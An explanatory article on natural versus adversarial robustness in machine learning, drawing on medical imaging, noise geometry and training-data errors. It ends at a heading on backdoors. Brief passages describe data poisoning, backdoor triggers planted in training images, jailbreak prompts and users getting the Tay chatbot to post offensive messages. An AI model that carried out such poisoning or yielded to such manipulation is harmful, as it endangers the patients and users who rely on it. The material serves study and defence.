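# Natural and Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning

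## What natural and adversarial robustness mean

In machine learning, robustness is a model's ability to keep performing well when its data change. Natural robustness, also called non-adversarial robustness, is robustness to changes that nobody made to cause failure. Adversarial robustness is robustness to deliberate attempts to make the model fail by manipulating its inputs, its training data or the model itself.

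A model that reads X-rays can fail in both ways. Most such models are classifiers, which sort each image into a class such as "cancer" or "no cancer". The classifier gives each image a score and flags it as suspicious if the score passes a threshold set in advance. If a hospital buys a new scanner, its images may be slightly sharper or noisier, which can shift the scores while the threshold stays the same. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, simulated this for mammograms (breast X-rays). They reported Youden's index, which adds the share of cancers caught (sensitivity) to the share of healthy cases cleared (specificity) and subtracts one. On one make of scanner new to the classifier, the index rose from 0.295 to 0.651 after they realigned the scores with those from the original scanner,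 without using any diagnoses. The classifier could still rank sick above healthy, so most of the loss in performance came from the mismatch between the scores and the threshold. On two other makes, the balance between sensitivity and specificity had also shifted, but realignment left the index almost unchanged.

A new threshold does not always fix the problem. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested one commercial product on 22,673 examinations from a Swiss screening programme. At a single threshold, the product caught 90.5% of the cancers on Siemens machines and 65.7% on Philips machines. The Philips figure is based on only 35 cancers, so the true gap is uncertain, but the product also scored Philips images about ten points lower out of 100 after adjusting for age, breast density and medical history. With a separate threshold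 for Philips machines, it still caught only 77.1% of the cancers on them. According to an executive at the vendor, the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

Someone can also alter the pixels deliberately while the scanner stays the same. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. It was right on 94.9% of unaltered test images. For each image, they then searched for changes too slight for a person to notice that would make the classifier give the wrong answer. Accuracy fell to 0%, while the classifier's average confidence rose from 96.1% to 100%. That search had full access to the classifier, but changes computed on a similar, separately trained classifier still cut accuracy to 15.1%. A dishonest clinic might want to fake a positive chest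 X-ray because it can justify better-paid procedures such as biopsies. The weakness persists. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) cites reviews that find it across chest X-ray classifiers, and *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) also reports misdiagnoses caused by changes invisible to the eye.

### Basic terms

A distribution, written $P(X,Y)$, describes how often each input $X$ occurs together with each correct answer $Y$. Developers usually assume that the data a model handles in use will have the same distribution as its training data, or one very close to it. This assumption can easily fail in medicine. *From Adults to Children* (2026), a benchmark of chest X-ray models, explains that hospitals differ in scanners, protocols and patients, and that a model trained on adults' X-rays may have to read children's.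 Distribution shift is any such difference between the training data and the data a model is later used on. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) write it as $P_{train}(X,Y) \neq P_{test}(X,Y)$ in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*.

Distribution shifts differ in which part of the distribution changes. A new scanner changes the images but not the relation between image and disease (covariate shift). An epidemic makes the disease more common (label shift). A revised medical definition changes the right answer for the same image (concept shift). Even within one hospital, some shifts can harm performance more than others. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) found that a change of scanner affected performance on chest X-rays more than a change in the mix of patients.

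A perturbation is a change to an input that should leave the correct answer unchanged. Zhang and colleagues write adversarial perturbations as $(X,Y) \to (X+\delta,Y)$, where the image $X$ changes by $\delta$ and the diagnosis $Y$ stays the same. This notation doesn't require an adversary, so it can also describe natural perturbations. *Pulmonary abnormality screening on chest x-rays from different machine specifications* reports that mobile X-ray machines add extra noise because their generators have less power, and $\delta$ could equally represent that noise.

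A model goes through four stages. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit a set of examples. In testing, the developer measures the model on examples held back from training. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples for a particular job, and deployment is use on real inputs. Development covers everything before deployment. Ordinary testing is poor at catching natural failures because developers often draw the test images from the same source as the training images. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* warns that a model's weakness on images from other hospitals' machines then goes unnoticed.

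A foundation model is trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, either by fine-tuning or by prompting (putting instructions and examples in its input). Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* that such models make development and deployment harder to distinguish.

An attacker is anyone who deliberately tries to make the model fail, whether a stranger or a legitimate user like the dishonest clinic. A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the security field, call these goal, knowledge and capability. Knowledge ranges from full access to the model ("white-box") to only being able to submit inputs and see the outputs ("black-box"). *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic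 perturbations* grades knowledge by what the attacker knows about the patient. An attacker with a copy of the exact tissue image can tailor a perturbation to it, one who knows only the diagnosis needs a perturbation that works on the whole class, and one who knows neither needs a perturbation that works on all images.

Attackers' capabilities vary as much. A pirate who streams a boxing match past a copyright filter has to keep the match watchable, while someone who steals a locked phone can show its camera anything. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives both examples. It found no compelling example of a real system whose attacker would have to keep the change undetectable, although most research at the time assumed this condition. Some attacks go beyond perturbations. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine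 and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, used a second model to add cancerous tissue to mammograms or remove it. The edited images misled a diagnosis model in 69.1% of the cases it had first got right. Five radiologists who were asked to pick out the fakes recognised between 29% and 71% of them.

### Whether accidents count as adversarial

Xian and colleagues define natural robustness as resistance to natural variations in the data distribution. They define adversarial robustness as resistance to "accidental or deliberate malicious data manipulations", such as attacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent). Their examples of accidental manipulation are inadvertently cropping an image or deleting a piece of text, which can mislead the model as an attack would.

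*Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) separates perturbations that happen by chance or accident from those that an attacker crafts, and argues that adversarial robustness is not necessarily a valid measure of resistance to the accidental kind. Zhang and colleagues introduce adversarial robustness as a matter of intentionally manipulated prompts, but they also include spelling mistakes and bad grammar in it.

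Xian and colleagues have a point that accidents can have the same effects as attacks. *AI in Dermato-Oncology* reports that adding one wrong diagnostic word to the input, along with a picture of a skin lesion, cut the accuracy of three leading models from about 60% to near zero, and notes that similar contamination can be inadvertent. Accidents still fit better under natural robustness, because a technician who crops an image by mistake, unlike an attacker, will not study the hospital's new image check and crop the next image differently to get past it.

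### Intent, search and form

Much of the muddle comes from the word "adversarial" itself, which runs together three criteria:

- **Intent**: someone wants the failure.
- **Search**: a person or a procedure selected the input because it makes the model fail.
- **Form**: the input is artificial, something that no camera, scanner or writer would ordinarily produce.

Published definitions of adversarial examples emphasise different features. Gilmer and colleagues define them by intent, so an input counts if an adversary supplied it, whatever it looks like. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, describes adversarial perturbations as imperceptible, non-random modifications that maximise a model's error. This definition covers how a perturbation looks and how it is found, but doesn't mention an adversary.

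A chest X-ray that a dishonest clinic has altered by the method of Finlayson and colleagues is adversarial by all the criteria. The clinic wants the wrong diagnosis, an algorithm searched for the change that produces it, and no scanner would have made that pattern of pixels.

ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs, is both natural and adversarial. To build it, *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) collected pictures from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist and removed those that a standard image classifier recognised. This search for classifier errors makes the selection adversarial, but the images themselves are natural because nobody retouched them and the people who uploaded them weren't trying to fool a classifier.

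Form can also occur without intent. *RobustART* (2021) describes ImageNet-C as applying 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur and simulated weather, to ordinary photographs, each at five levels of severity. The images are artificial, but the corruptions are the same for every model tested. Intent occurs alone in what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, in which the attacker submits an ordinary, unmodified input and hopes the model gets it wrong.

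It follows that nobody can infer intent from the input. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a vandal who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, but the wind can also blow it over, and the camera records the same scene in both cases. A score on an "adversarial" benchmark may also carry no information about attackers. Poor accuracy on ImageNet-A shows that hard photographs exist and that a search will find them, but not how often anyone will exploit them.

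### Stages and causes

Both the cause of a data change and the stage at which it happens matter. Xian and colleagues describe five combinations of clean and manipulated data. In setting 2, the data shift naturally between development and deployment, without manipulation. An attacker perturbs the deployment data in setting 3, the training data in setting 4, and both in setting 5. Xian and colleagues explain setting 1, an "adversarial distribution shift", the least. They probably mean that the attacker supplies a whole stream of new inputs and doesn't need to alter existing ones. The grid below shows the five settings along with the remaining combinations.

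| Where the data change | Nobody wants the failure | Someone wants the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Specialists disagree about a diagnosis, so some training labels are wrong | Someone tampers with medical terms in the training text (setting 4) |
| The whole stream of inputs in deployment | A hospital replaces its scanner (setting 2) | Spammers compose images from scratch to carry advertisements past a filter (setting 1) |
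| Single inputs in deployment | A technician crops an X-ray by mistake | A clinic alters the pixels of an X-ray (setting 3) |
| Training data and inputs together | Sick patients' training images come mostly from one mobile machine, and healthy patients later use it | Someone plants a noise pattern in training images and later adds the same pattern to an input (setting 5) |

Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The planted noise pattern creates a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off during use. Xian and colleagues cite a demonstration of this attack on MedCLIP, a model of medical images and text. The imagined case of the mobile machine is the natural counterpart. The classifier has learned a spurious feature, one that goes with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it, so the machine's noise works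 like a trigger even though nobody planted it.

Two cells on the left are debatable. Under Xian and colleagues' definition, the technician's mistake would belong in the right-hand column. The new scanner could go a row or two away, because a shift is a mismatch between two stages, and the developer of the Swiss product might equally have prevented the problem by training on more Philips images.

### Two research communities

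The vocabulary came from two groups of researchers who worked largely apart. The security group began with spam. Biggio and Roli trace this work to 2004, when Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could fool a simple spam filter and leave the message readable. Real spammers were already misspelling suspicious words and adding innocent ones. In 2005 they moved their text into images. Filter makers responded with software that reads text in images, so the spammers added noise to the images. Security researchers insist on threat models because this contest taught them to consider what an opponent would do next.

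In 2014, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that imperceptible changes to photographs could mislead deep networks that recognise objects. Many papers followed, and Biggio and Roli complain that many of them treated 2014 as the start of the subject and rediscovered what spam researchers already knew. Gilmer and colleagues add that papers on defences against small perturbations seldom described a realistic attacker.

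The other group started from statistics, and its work does not involve an opponent. In 2000 Hidetoshi Shimodaira published a way to correct for covariate shift by giving more weight to the training examples that best represent the later data, and "dataset shift" became the general name for the problem. Computer-vision researchers began studying it with collections of damaged images such as ImageNet-C. In medicine the problem is also called "domain shift" or "acquisition shift". *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography system went live at 12 sites, in a trial that did not affect patients' care, the data had shifted enough to require a new threshold.

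The groups have since borrowed from each other. *Natural Adversarial Examples* built the ImageNet-A dataset from unaltered photographs, as a researcher studying dataset shift would. But it also discarded any image for which the classifier gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. The paper explains that this filter was meant to make the remaining errors resemble those of an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer.

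## Average error, worst-case error and the link between them

Researchers who study distribution shift average a model's errors over the data it will be used on. Security researchers let an attacker pick the most damaging change to each input, then average the resulting errors. Both calculations use a loss function $L$, which scores how wrong a prediction is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and its average is the error rate.

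For natural robustness, the quantity to keep low is the expected loss under the shifted distribution:

$$R_{nat}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{test}}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

The model $f_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, turns an input $x$, such as an X-ray, into a prediction, and $y$ is the correct answer. The notation $(x,y)\sim P_{test}$ means that each pair of input and answer is drawn at random from the deployment distribution, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over these pairs. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of training methods, uses the same expression for data without a distribution shift and calls it natural risk. Training lowers the average loss on examples from $P_{train}$, so a low training loss doesn't guarantee a low $R_{nat}$ if $P_{train}$ and $P_{test}$ differ.

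Adversarial risk has a maximum inside the average:

$$R_{adv}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

For each input, the attacker searches the allowed set $S$ for the perturbation $\delta$ that gives the largest loss. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) allows any perturbation that produces a valid image within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original. The distance is either the largest change to any one pixel value or the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). Adversarial training looks for the weights that minimise the average of these largest losses over $P$, the distribution of the inputs before the attacker alters them. Related methods take the maximum over whole distributions instead of single inputs.

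Suppose a scanner can add any of 1,000 equally likely noise patterns to an X-ray, and exactly one flips the diagnosis. The average error over the patterns is 0.1%, but the worst-case error is 100%.

Over the same set of changes, worst-case error is always at least as high as average error. But the two are usually measured over different changes, so neither bounds the other. For example, a new scanner may alter an image by far more than $\epsilon$, so a model that withstands every perturbation in $S$ can still fail on the new scanner's images.

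A third quantity, probabilistic robustness, lies between the two. It is the chance that a prediction stays correct when its input is perturbed at random. It is an average, like natural risk, but it covers only points near a known input, like adversarial risk. *Towards Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions using Mixture of Class Specific Experts* (2023) adds that ordinary corruptions are the same for every classifier, while an attacker tailors the perturbation to one. Retraining the model leaves the scanner's noise unchanged but may change the most damaging $\delta$.

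### Stable accidents and adaptive attackers

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, use the difference between average and worst-case error to distinguish accidents from attacks. They argue that accidental failures, once identified, occur at fairly stable rates. With a large enough dataset, a developer can cover the common faults and estimate how often each will occur, although a rare "black swan" may still appear. Attackers keep changing their methods, so past attacks are much less useful for predicting the next one. They therefore treat accidents as a problem of minimising average loss, and attacks as a game in which the defender minimises the largest loss an opponent can inflict.

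In their example, ordinary use triggers a failure once in a million times. An attacker who controls the conditions that lead to that failure might trigger it every time.

The arithmetic is short. If each random try has a probability $p$ of hitting the failure, it misses with probability $1-p$, and $k$ independent tries all miss with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

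$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If $p$ is one in a million, 10,000 random tests have only a 1% chance of finding the failure. The chance rises to about 63% with a million tests and about 95% with three million. An attacker who knows how to trigger the failure will do so on the first try, so $p$ is 1.

A busy service can easily receive a million requests, so its operator should expect this failure to happen eventually. An attacker mainly changes how often it happens. A million ordinary requests cause one failure on average, but someone who knows how to trigger the failure can make every request fail. Attackers who don't yet know how can still do better than chance by using the model's response to one attempt to guide the next.

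The calculation also helps explain why the two fields judge success differently. Halving an accident rate is worthwhile because it halves the expected number of accidents. Qi and colleagues note, however, that a security defence loses most of its credibility once a single adaptive attack gets past it.

Error rates are stable only while the distribution is, so natural shifts can make past rates useless too. The Swiss mammography product caught a much smaller share of cancers on Philips machines than on Siemens machines, so a hospital that switched from one to the other could not have relied on its old figures.

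Qi and colleagues describe a grey area between accident and attack, in which casual users enter adversarial inputs out of curiosity or for amusement and the system behaves inappropriately or harmfully. They cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users got it to post offensive messages. Because such users search for failures, their inputs are not random draws from ordinary use, and the one-in-a-million rate would underestimate how often they cause failures. But most of them won't search thoroughly enough to find the maximum in $R_{adv}$. If one of them publishes a prompt that works, others can reuse it.

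### One set of errors, two measurements

A model's errors on inputs with random noise and its errors under attack can have a common source. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) describe both using the error set $E$, which contains every input the model gets wrong. They assume that noise and small perturbations leave the correct answer unchanged.

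Corruption robustness is the probability that a randomly corrupted image falls outside the error set:

$$\mathbb{P}_{x\sim q}[x\notin E]$$

Here $q$ is the distribution of corrupted images, for example photographs with random noise added. Adversarial robustness is the probability that an unaltered image, from the distribution $p$, lies farther than $\epsilon$ from the nearest error:

$$\mathbb{P}_{x\sim p}[d(x,E)>\epsilon]$$

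Corruption robustness depends on how often noise moves an image $x$ into the error set $E$. Adversarial robustness depends on $d(x,E)$, the distance from $x$ to the closest point in $E$. In general, the size of the error set doesn't determine its distance from the image, so inferring one measurement from the other requires some knowledge of the set's shape.

The simplest shape belongs to a linear classifier, whose decision boundary is a flat plane with the errors on the far side. Take a clean image $x_0$ at distance $d$ from that plane, and add independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. Noise that runs parallel to the plane can't cause an error. Only the component that points straight at the plane matters, and it is itself Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. The model errs when this component exceeds $d$, which happens with probability

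$$\mu=\Phi(-d/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. Solving for the distance gives the formula that Ford and colleagues use:

$$d(x_0,E)=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

The minus sign is there because $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is negative whenever the error rate is below one half.

Suppose the model misclassifies 1% of noisy copies of an image when $\sigma=0.1$, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 from the original image. The typical length of the noise is $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, have 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, so $n$ is 3,072 and a typical noisy copy is 5.54 from the original, about 24 times as far as the nearest error.

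The gap comes from the number of dimensions. If an image had three pixel values, a typical noisy copy would lie 0.17 from the original, closer than the nearest error. With 3,072 values, random noise spreads over thousands of directions, and almost none of it points toward the boundary. An attacker can aim the whole perturbation at the boundary.

Reducing the error rate in noise moves the nearest error away only slowly. If the rate fell from 1% to one in a million at the same noise level, the distance to the nearest error would grow from 0.23 to about 0.48. Ford and colleagues calculate that even with very strong noise ($\sigma=0.6$), the error rate would have to be below $10^{-15}$ for the nearest error to be more than 5 away. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they found that changes smaller than this were almost imperceptible.

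*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already proved that a classifier's robustness to random noise is clearly distinct from its robustness to adversarial perturbations. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extended a known relation between the two from linear to nonlinear classifiers.

### What geometry guarantees

Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so the formula might tell us nothing about them. Part of it survives for any boundary at all, thanks to a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Take Gaussian noise around $x_0$, and let $\mu$ be the probability that a noisy copy is an error, with $\mu$ below one half. Let $\epsilon^*$ be the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error. Then

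$$\epsilon^*\le-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

with equality when the error set is everything on one side of a plane. The usual form of the theorem says that the share of noisy copies within a distance $t$ of an error is at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+t/\sigma)$. At the median distance that share is one half. The expression inside $\Phi$ therefore can't be greater than zero, and rearranging it gives the bound. In the running example, 99% of the noisy copies are classified correctly, yet at least half of all the copies lie within 0.23 of an error.

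The theorem holds for any model, however it was trained and whatever the shape of its error set, as long as the noise is Gaussian. A flat boundary is the best case because, for a given error rate, no other shape puts the median noisy copy farther from the nearest error.

But the guarantee covers noisy copies, not the clean image at their center. A model could be right on everything within 5.71 of a clean image and wrong on everything beyond. In 3,072 dimensions, noise with $\sigma=0.1$ would land outside that radius about 1% of the time. The typical noisy copy would be less than 0.2 from an error, as the theorem requires, while the clean image would be 5.71 from one. So a positive error rate in noise doesn't by itself prove that an attacker can fool the model with a tiny change to a clean image. To draw that conclusion, Ford and colleagues need evidence that the decision boundaries of real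 networks look roughly flat from the clean image.

Other theorems of this type concern the distribution of clean data and suggest that every imperfect classifier must be vulnerable, but their assumptions may not fit real images. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated how strongly real datasets show the geometric property behind these theorems, and concluded that this property is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. More robust classifiers may therefore be possible.

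### How closely networks follow the linear prediction

Ford and colleagues compared five networks with the formula. Three classified CIFAR-10 images; one had ordinary training, one was trained on images with added noise, and one had adversarial training. The other two classified ImageNet photographs, one trained with noise and one without. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network's error rate was 1%. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that raises the loss and moves the image back into the allowed set if it leaves.

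Most test images fell close to the formula's predicted line. The adversarially trained network deviated from it most, with errors farther away than predicted. The distances are only estimates, since PGD can miss the nearest error and make a network look safer than it is. Computing the exact distances would require solving an intractable (NP-hard) problem for every image.

The error rate for one class can give a fair estimate of the distance to the nearest error in that class, but not of the distance to the nearest error of any kind. In one ImageNet example, with noise at $\sigma=0.08$, the network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula puts the nearest "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and a search aimed at that class found one at 0.189. A search that accepted any wrong class found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024.

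The five networks also came close to the isoperimetric bound. For each test image, Ford and colleagues took 1,000 noisy copies and estimated their median distance to an error. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training had increased this distance mainly by lowering the error rate in noise, because a network near the bound can't gain much distance while its error rate stays the same.

Because average and worst-case error are linked, measuring accuracy in Gaussian noise can help show whether a defence works. Several published defences had seemed to stop attacks because they flattened the loss, which left gradient searches with no direction to follow, but the errors were still there. None of these defences improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a noise test, which needs no gradients, could have warned their designers.

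In the linear case, the position of the boundary determines both $\mu$ and $d$, and either can be calculated from the other. The paper's title suggests that adversarial examples follow from errors in noise, but the mathematics does not give the relationship a direction.

### Why random noise rarely finds the nearest error

Later work seems at first to contradict this link. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found that networks often withstand random noise several times as large as the perturbation that fools them. They tested classifiers on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as aeroplanes and cats. In the median pair, the classifier was right on 95.8% of the test images, and an attack succeeded on 90.0%. They then tested each vulnerable image with 2,000 random perturbations up to five times as long as the successful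 attack. Only 2.6% of the images were misclassified even once. At ten times the length, 40.6% were.

Their theorem explains the pattern. If a flat boundary lies at distance $\epsilon$ and the noise is spread evenly through a ball of radius $\delta$, the chance that a random perturbation crosses the boundary is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{\epsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}$$

With 3,072 pixel values and noise ten times as long as the attack, the chance that a single noise sample causes an error is about one in ten million. By the formula for repeated tries, the chance of at least one error in 2,000 samples is then about 0.02%.

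The theorem agrees with Ford and colleagues when the two are compared at the same noise size. In their example, the noise was 24 times as long as the shortest attack. At that ratio the theorem allows an error rate of up to about 3%, which is consistent with their 1%. Noise only ten times as long as the attack hardly ever reaches a flat boundary, but if noise is strong enough to cause a 1% error rate, a much smaller attack exists.

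The measured rates are nevertheless far higher than the bound for a flat boundary (40.6% of images against 0.02%). Perhaps the boundaries curve towards the images at larger distances. The search followed a gradient direction, so it may also have overestimated the distance to the nearest error. The theorem is better at explaining why random errors are rare than at predicting their exact frequency.

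Image size has the effect the theorem predicts. On ImageNet photographs, which have about 150,000 pixel values, Sutton and colleagues could successfully attack 94.2% of the images for one standard network and 97.1% for another. Random noise ten times as large as the attack perturbations caused errors on only 2.5% and 1.4% of the vulnerable images.

They also found that random noise does reveal the weakness when the two classes touch, so that typical inputs lie almost on the boundary. Noise of a fixed size then keeps causing errors however many dimensions there are. With a small gap between the inputs and the boundary, such errors become vanishingly rare in high dimensions, but an attacker can still push inputs across the boundary. A classifier that looks stable in noise tests may therefore still be vulnerable to attack.

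*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports a similar split for linear regression, a model that predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs. If we ignore any fixed fraction of the worst perturbations, however small, the loss under random perturbations approaches the ordinary loss as the dimension grows, but the gap between ordinary and adversarial loss doesn't disappear.

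This helps explain why robustness to attacks carries over to random perturbations better than the reverse. *PRBench* compared 13 training methods across 229 models and found that adversarial training generally improved robustness to random perturbations as well. Methods aimed at random perturbations kept more ordinary accuracy but did less against attacks. Moving the boundary away from an image in every direction also removes errors from the surrounding noise. But reducing the errors in noise may move the nearest error only a little, as the step from 0.23 to 0.48 showed.

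The link from noise training to adversarial robustness is the weaker one, and studies disagree on whether such training helps. Ford and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise moderately improved adversarial robustness. When Sutton and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, vulnerability to attack didn't fall significantly and accuracy dropped sharply. Noise training alone is therefore not a reliable defense against attackers.

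### Where the link stops

Ford and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 networks on the 15 corruptions of the standard benchmark and a few others. The table gives accuracy for four of these corruptions, averaged over five levels of severity. The network in the last column was trained on images with noise of up to $\sigma=0.1$.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training with Gaussian noise |
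|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise (random speckle, as in dim light) | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast change | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |

Both special kinds of training greatly improved accuracy on speckle and glass blur but reduced it on fog and contrast. At the most severe contrast level, accuracy was 85.7% after ordinary training and 55.3% after adversarial training. Average accuracy over all corruptions still rose from 76.3% to about 81%, so the average alone does not show these losses.

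*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Lopes and colleagues, 2019) uses spatial frequency to examine why adversarial training and noise training help against some corruptions and hurt against others. High frequencies carry fine detail, such as grain and sharp edges, and low frequencies carry broad variations in brightness. Noise and many kinds of blur mostly affect high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes affect low frequencies more. The paper found that both kinds of training make a network rely less on high frequencies and more on low ones, so it handles damage to fine detail better but becomes more vulnerable to corruptions at low frequencies.

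They checked this by adding noise of a fixed size at chosen frequencies. For noise confined to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two. But frequency is only part of the explanation. When they trained a network on noise with the same frequency profile as fog, its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%.

The link can disappear from the average when a broader set of changes is tested. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) tested ten common changes, including rotation, obstruction and colour shifts. They scored each network by dividing its accuracy on altered images by its accuracy on clean ones. The ordinary network averaged 0.85, and four adversarially trained networks averaged 0.84 or 0.85. Laugros and colleagues concluded that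 the two kinds of robustness are independent. That is a fair description of the average but not of Gaussian noise, for which adversarial training raised the score from 0.81 to between 0.91 and 0.96, as the geometry would suggest. The score for contrast fell from 0.87 to between 0.73 and 0.78.

They found no benefit in the other direction. A network trained on all ten changes scored 0.02 against a simple attack with full access to it, the same as the ordinary network.

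Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) found the same boundary with a different method in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*. They added random noise inside a small network that classifies pictures of clothing, then retrained the later layers. The noise varied most in the directions in which a chosen change to the images had moved the network's internal activity. Noise modelled on Gaussian-noise images protected the network against attacks about as well as noise modelled on the attacks themselves. Accuracy against one strong attack was 33% with the Gaussian-based noise and 25% with the attack-based noise, and against a weaker version it was 69% and 72%. Noise modelled on most other natural changes gave little or no protection against attacks. Noise modelled on motion blur, rotation or obstruction hardly helped with the other two either.

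Adversarial training can even make a model worse in noise. Ford and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In strong Gaussian noise, it classified 78.2% of the images correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network seems to have learned to turn each pixel black or white at a threshold. This removes small perturbations, but stronger noise pushes pixels across the threshold. The error set of such a network does not resemble one side of a plane, so the linear formula no longer applies.

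Robustness to noise does not ensure robustness to other small, accidental changes. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network on photographs with severe Gaussian noise, a corruption included in its training, and it classified 57% of them correctly. It classified only 10% correctly when tested on the benchmark's published copies of the same noisy photographs, which had been JPEG-compressed, leaving artefacts that people can hardly see.

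Ford and colleagues end by suggesting that the two research communities are working on essentially the same problem. Their evidence supports this for Gaussian noise and small distances around a known image, but many natural shifts don't have that form. A new hospital's X-rays are not noisy copies of the old hospital's, so there is no clean image $x_0$ from which to measure $d$. If a classifier has learned to recognise cows by the grass behind them, replacing the grass with a beach changes most of the picture, far more than any small $\epsilon$ allows. Dialects differ in words and grammar, and no value of $\sigma$ describes those differences.

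## Errors and poisoning in training data

A faulty training record changes the model's weights, so it can affect every later prediction, whereas an altered input can spoil only one. Xian and colleagues group accidental label noise and deliberate poisoning as development-stage robustness, since both corrupt the model while it is being built.

For each training record, the algorithm compares the model's output with the recorded answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. If someone has labelled a healthy lung "pneumonia", that record pulls the weights towards calling similar lungs diseased, while correct records of similar lungs pull them back. Each copy of a duplicated record pulls the weights again. An outdated page pulls them towards an answer that was right when its author wrote it, and an old collection of pages lacks later information. In *Diagnosing our datasets*,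 Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) searched large collections of web text for medical claims. One collection, C4, contains nothing about COVID because it predates the disease. They also found a "shockingly large fraction" of low-quality and duplicated documents.

### Why random errors partly cancel

Suppose a small share $\varepsilon$ of the training records is faulty. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, calculate how far the faults move the weights from $\theta_0$, the values that clean data alone would have given:

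$$\theta_\varepsilon-\theta_0\approx-\varepsilon H^{-1}g$$

Here $g$ is the average gradient of the faulty records at $\theta_0$. A gradient points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way, hence the minus sign. $H$ describes how sharply the loss on clean data curves around $\theta_0$, and the faulty records move the weights less in directions where it curves sharply. The formula assumes a smooth loss with a well-defined minimum.

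Because $g$ is an average, errors that pull in different directions partly cancel. Suppose a model with a single weight learns the usual dose of a drug by averaging 1,000 records. The right dose is 100 mg, and 100 of the records are wrong by 20 mg. If the errors are typing slips, as likely to be too high as too low, their sum is typically about $20\sqrt{100}=200$ mg, which moves the average by 0.2 mg. If an attacker makes all 100 too high, the sum is 2,000 mg and the average moves by 2 mg. With 100,000 records and the same 10% error rate, the typing slips typically move the average by only about 0.02 mg, but the attacker's errors still move it by 2 mg.

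An attacker can also concentrate the errors. Imagine 1,000 X-rays in ten groups of 100 similar images, and a classifier that gives every image the majority label in its group. If 60 wrong labels are spread evenly, each group contains six and the classifier's answers don't change. If all 60 are in one group, they outnumber the 40 correct labels, and the classifier gets that whole group wrong.

Accidental errors don't always cancel, though. If a clinic records every dose in the wrong unit, its errors all skew the data in the same direction and damage the model as an attacker's would, because the effect depends on how the errors align, regardless of their cause.

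### General damage and backdoors

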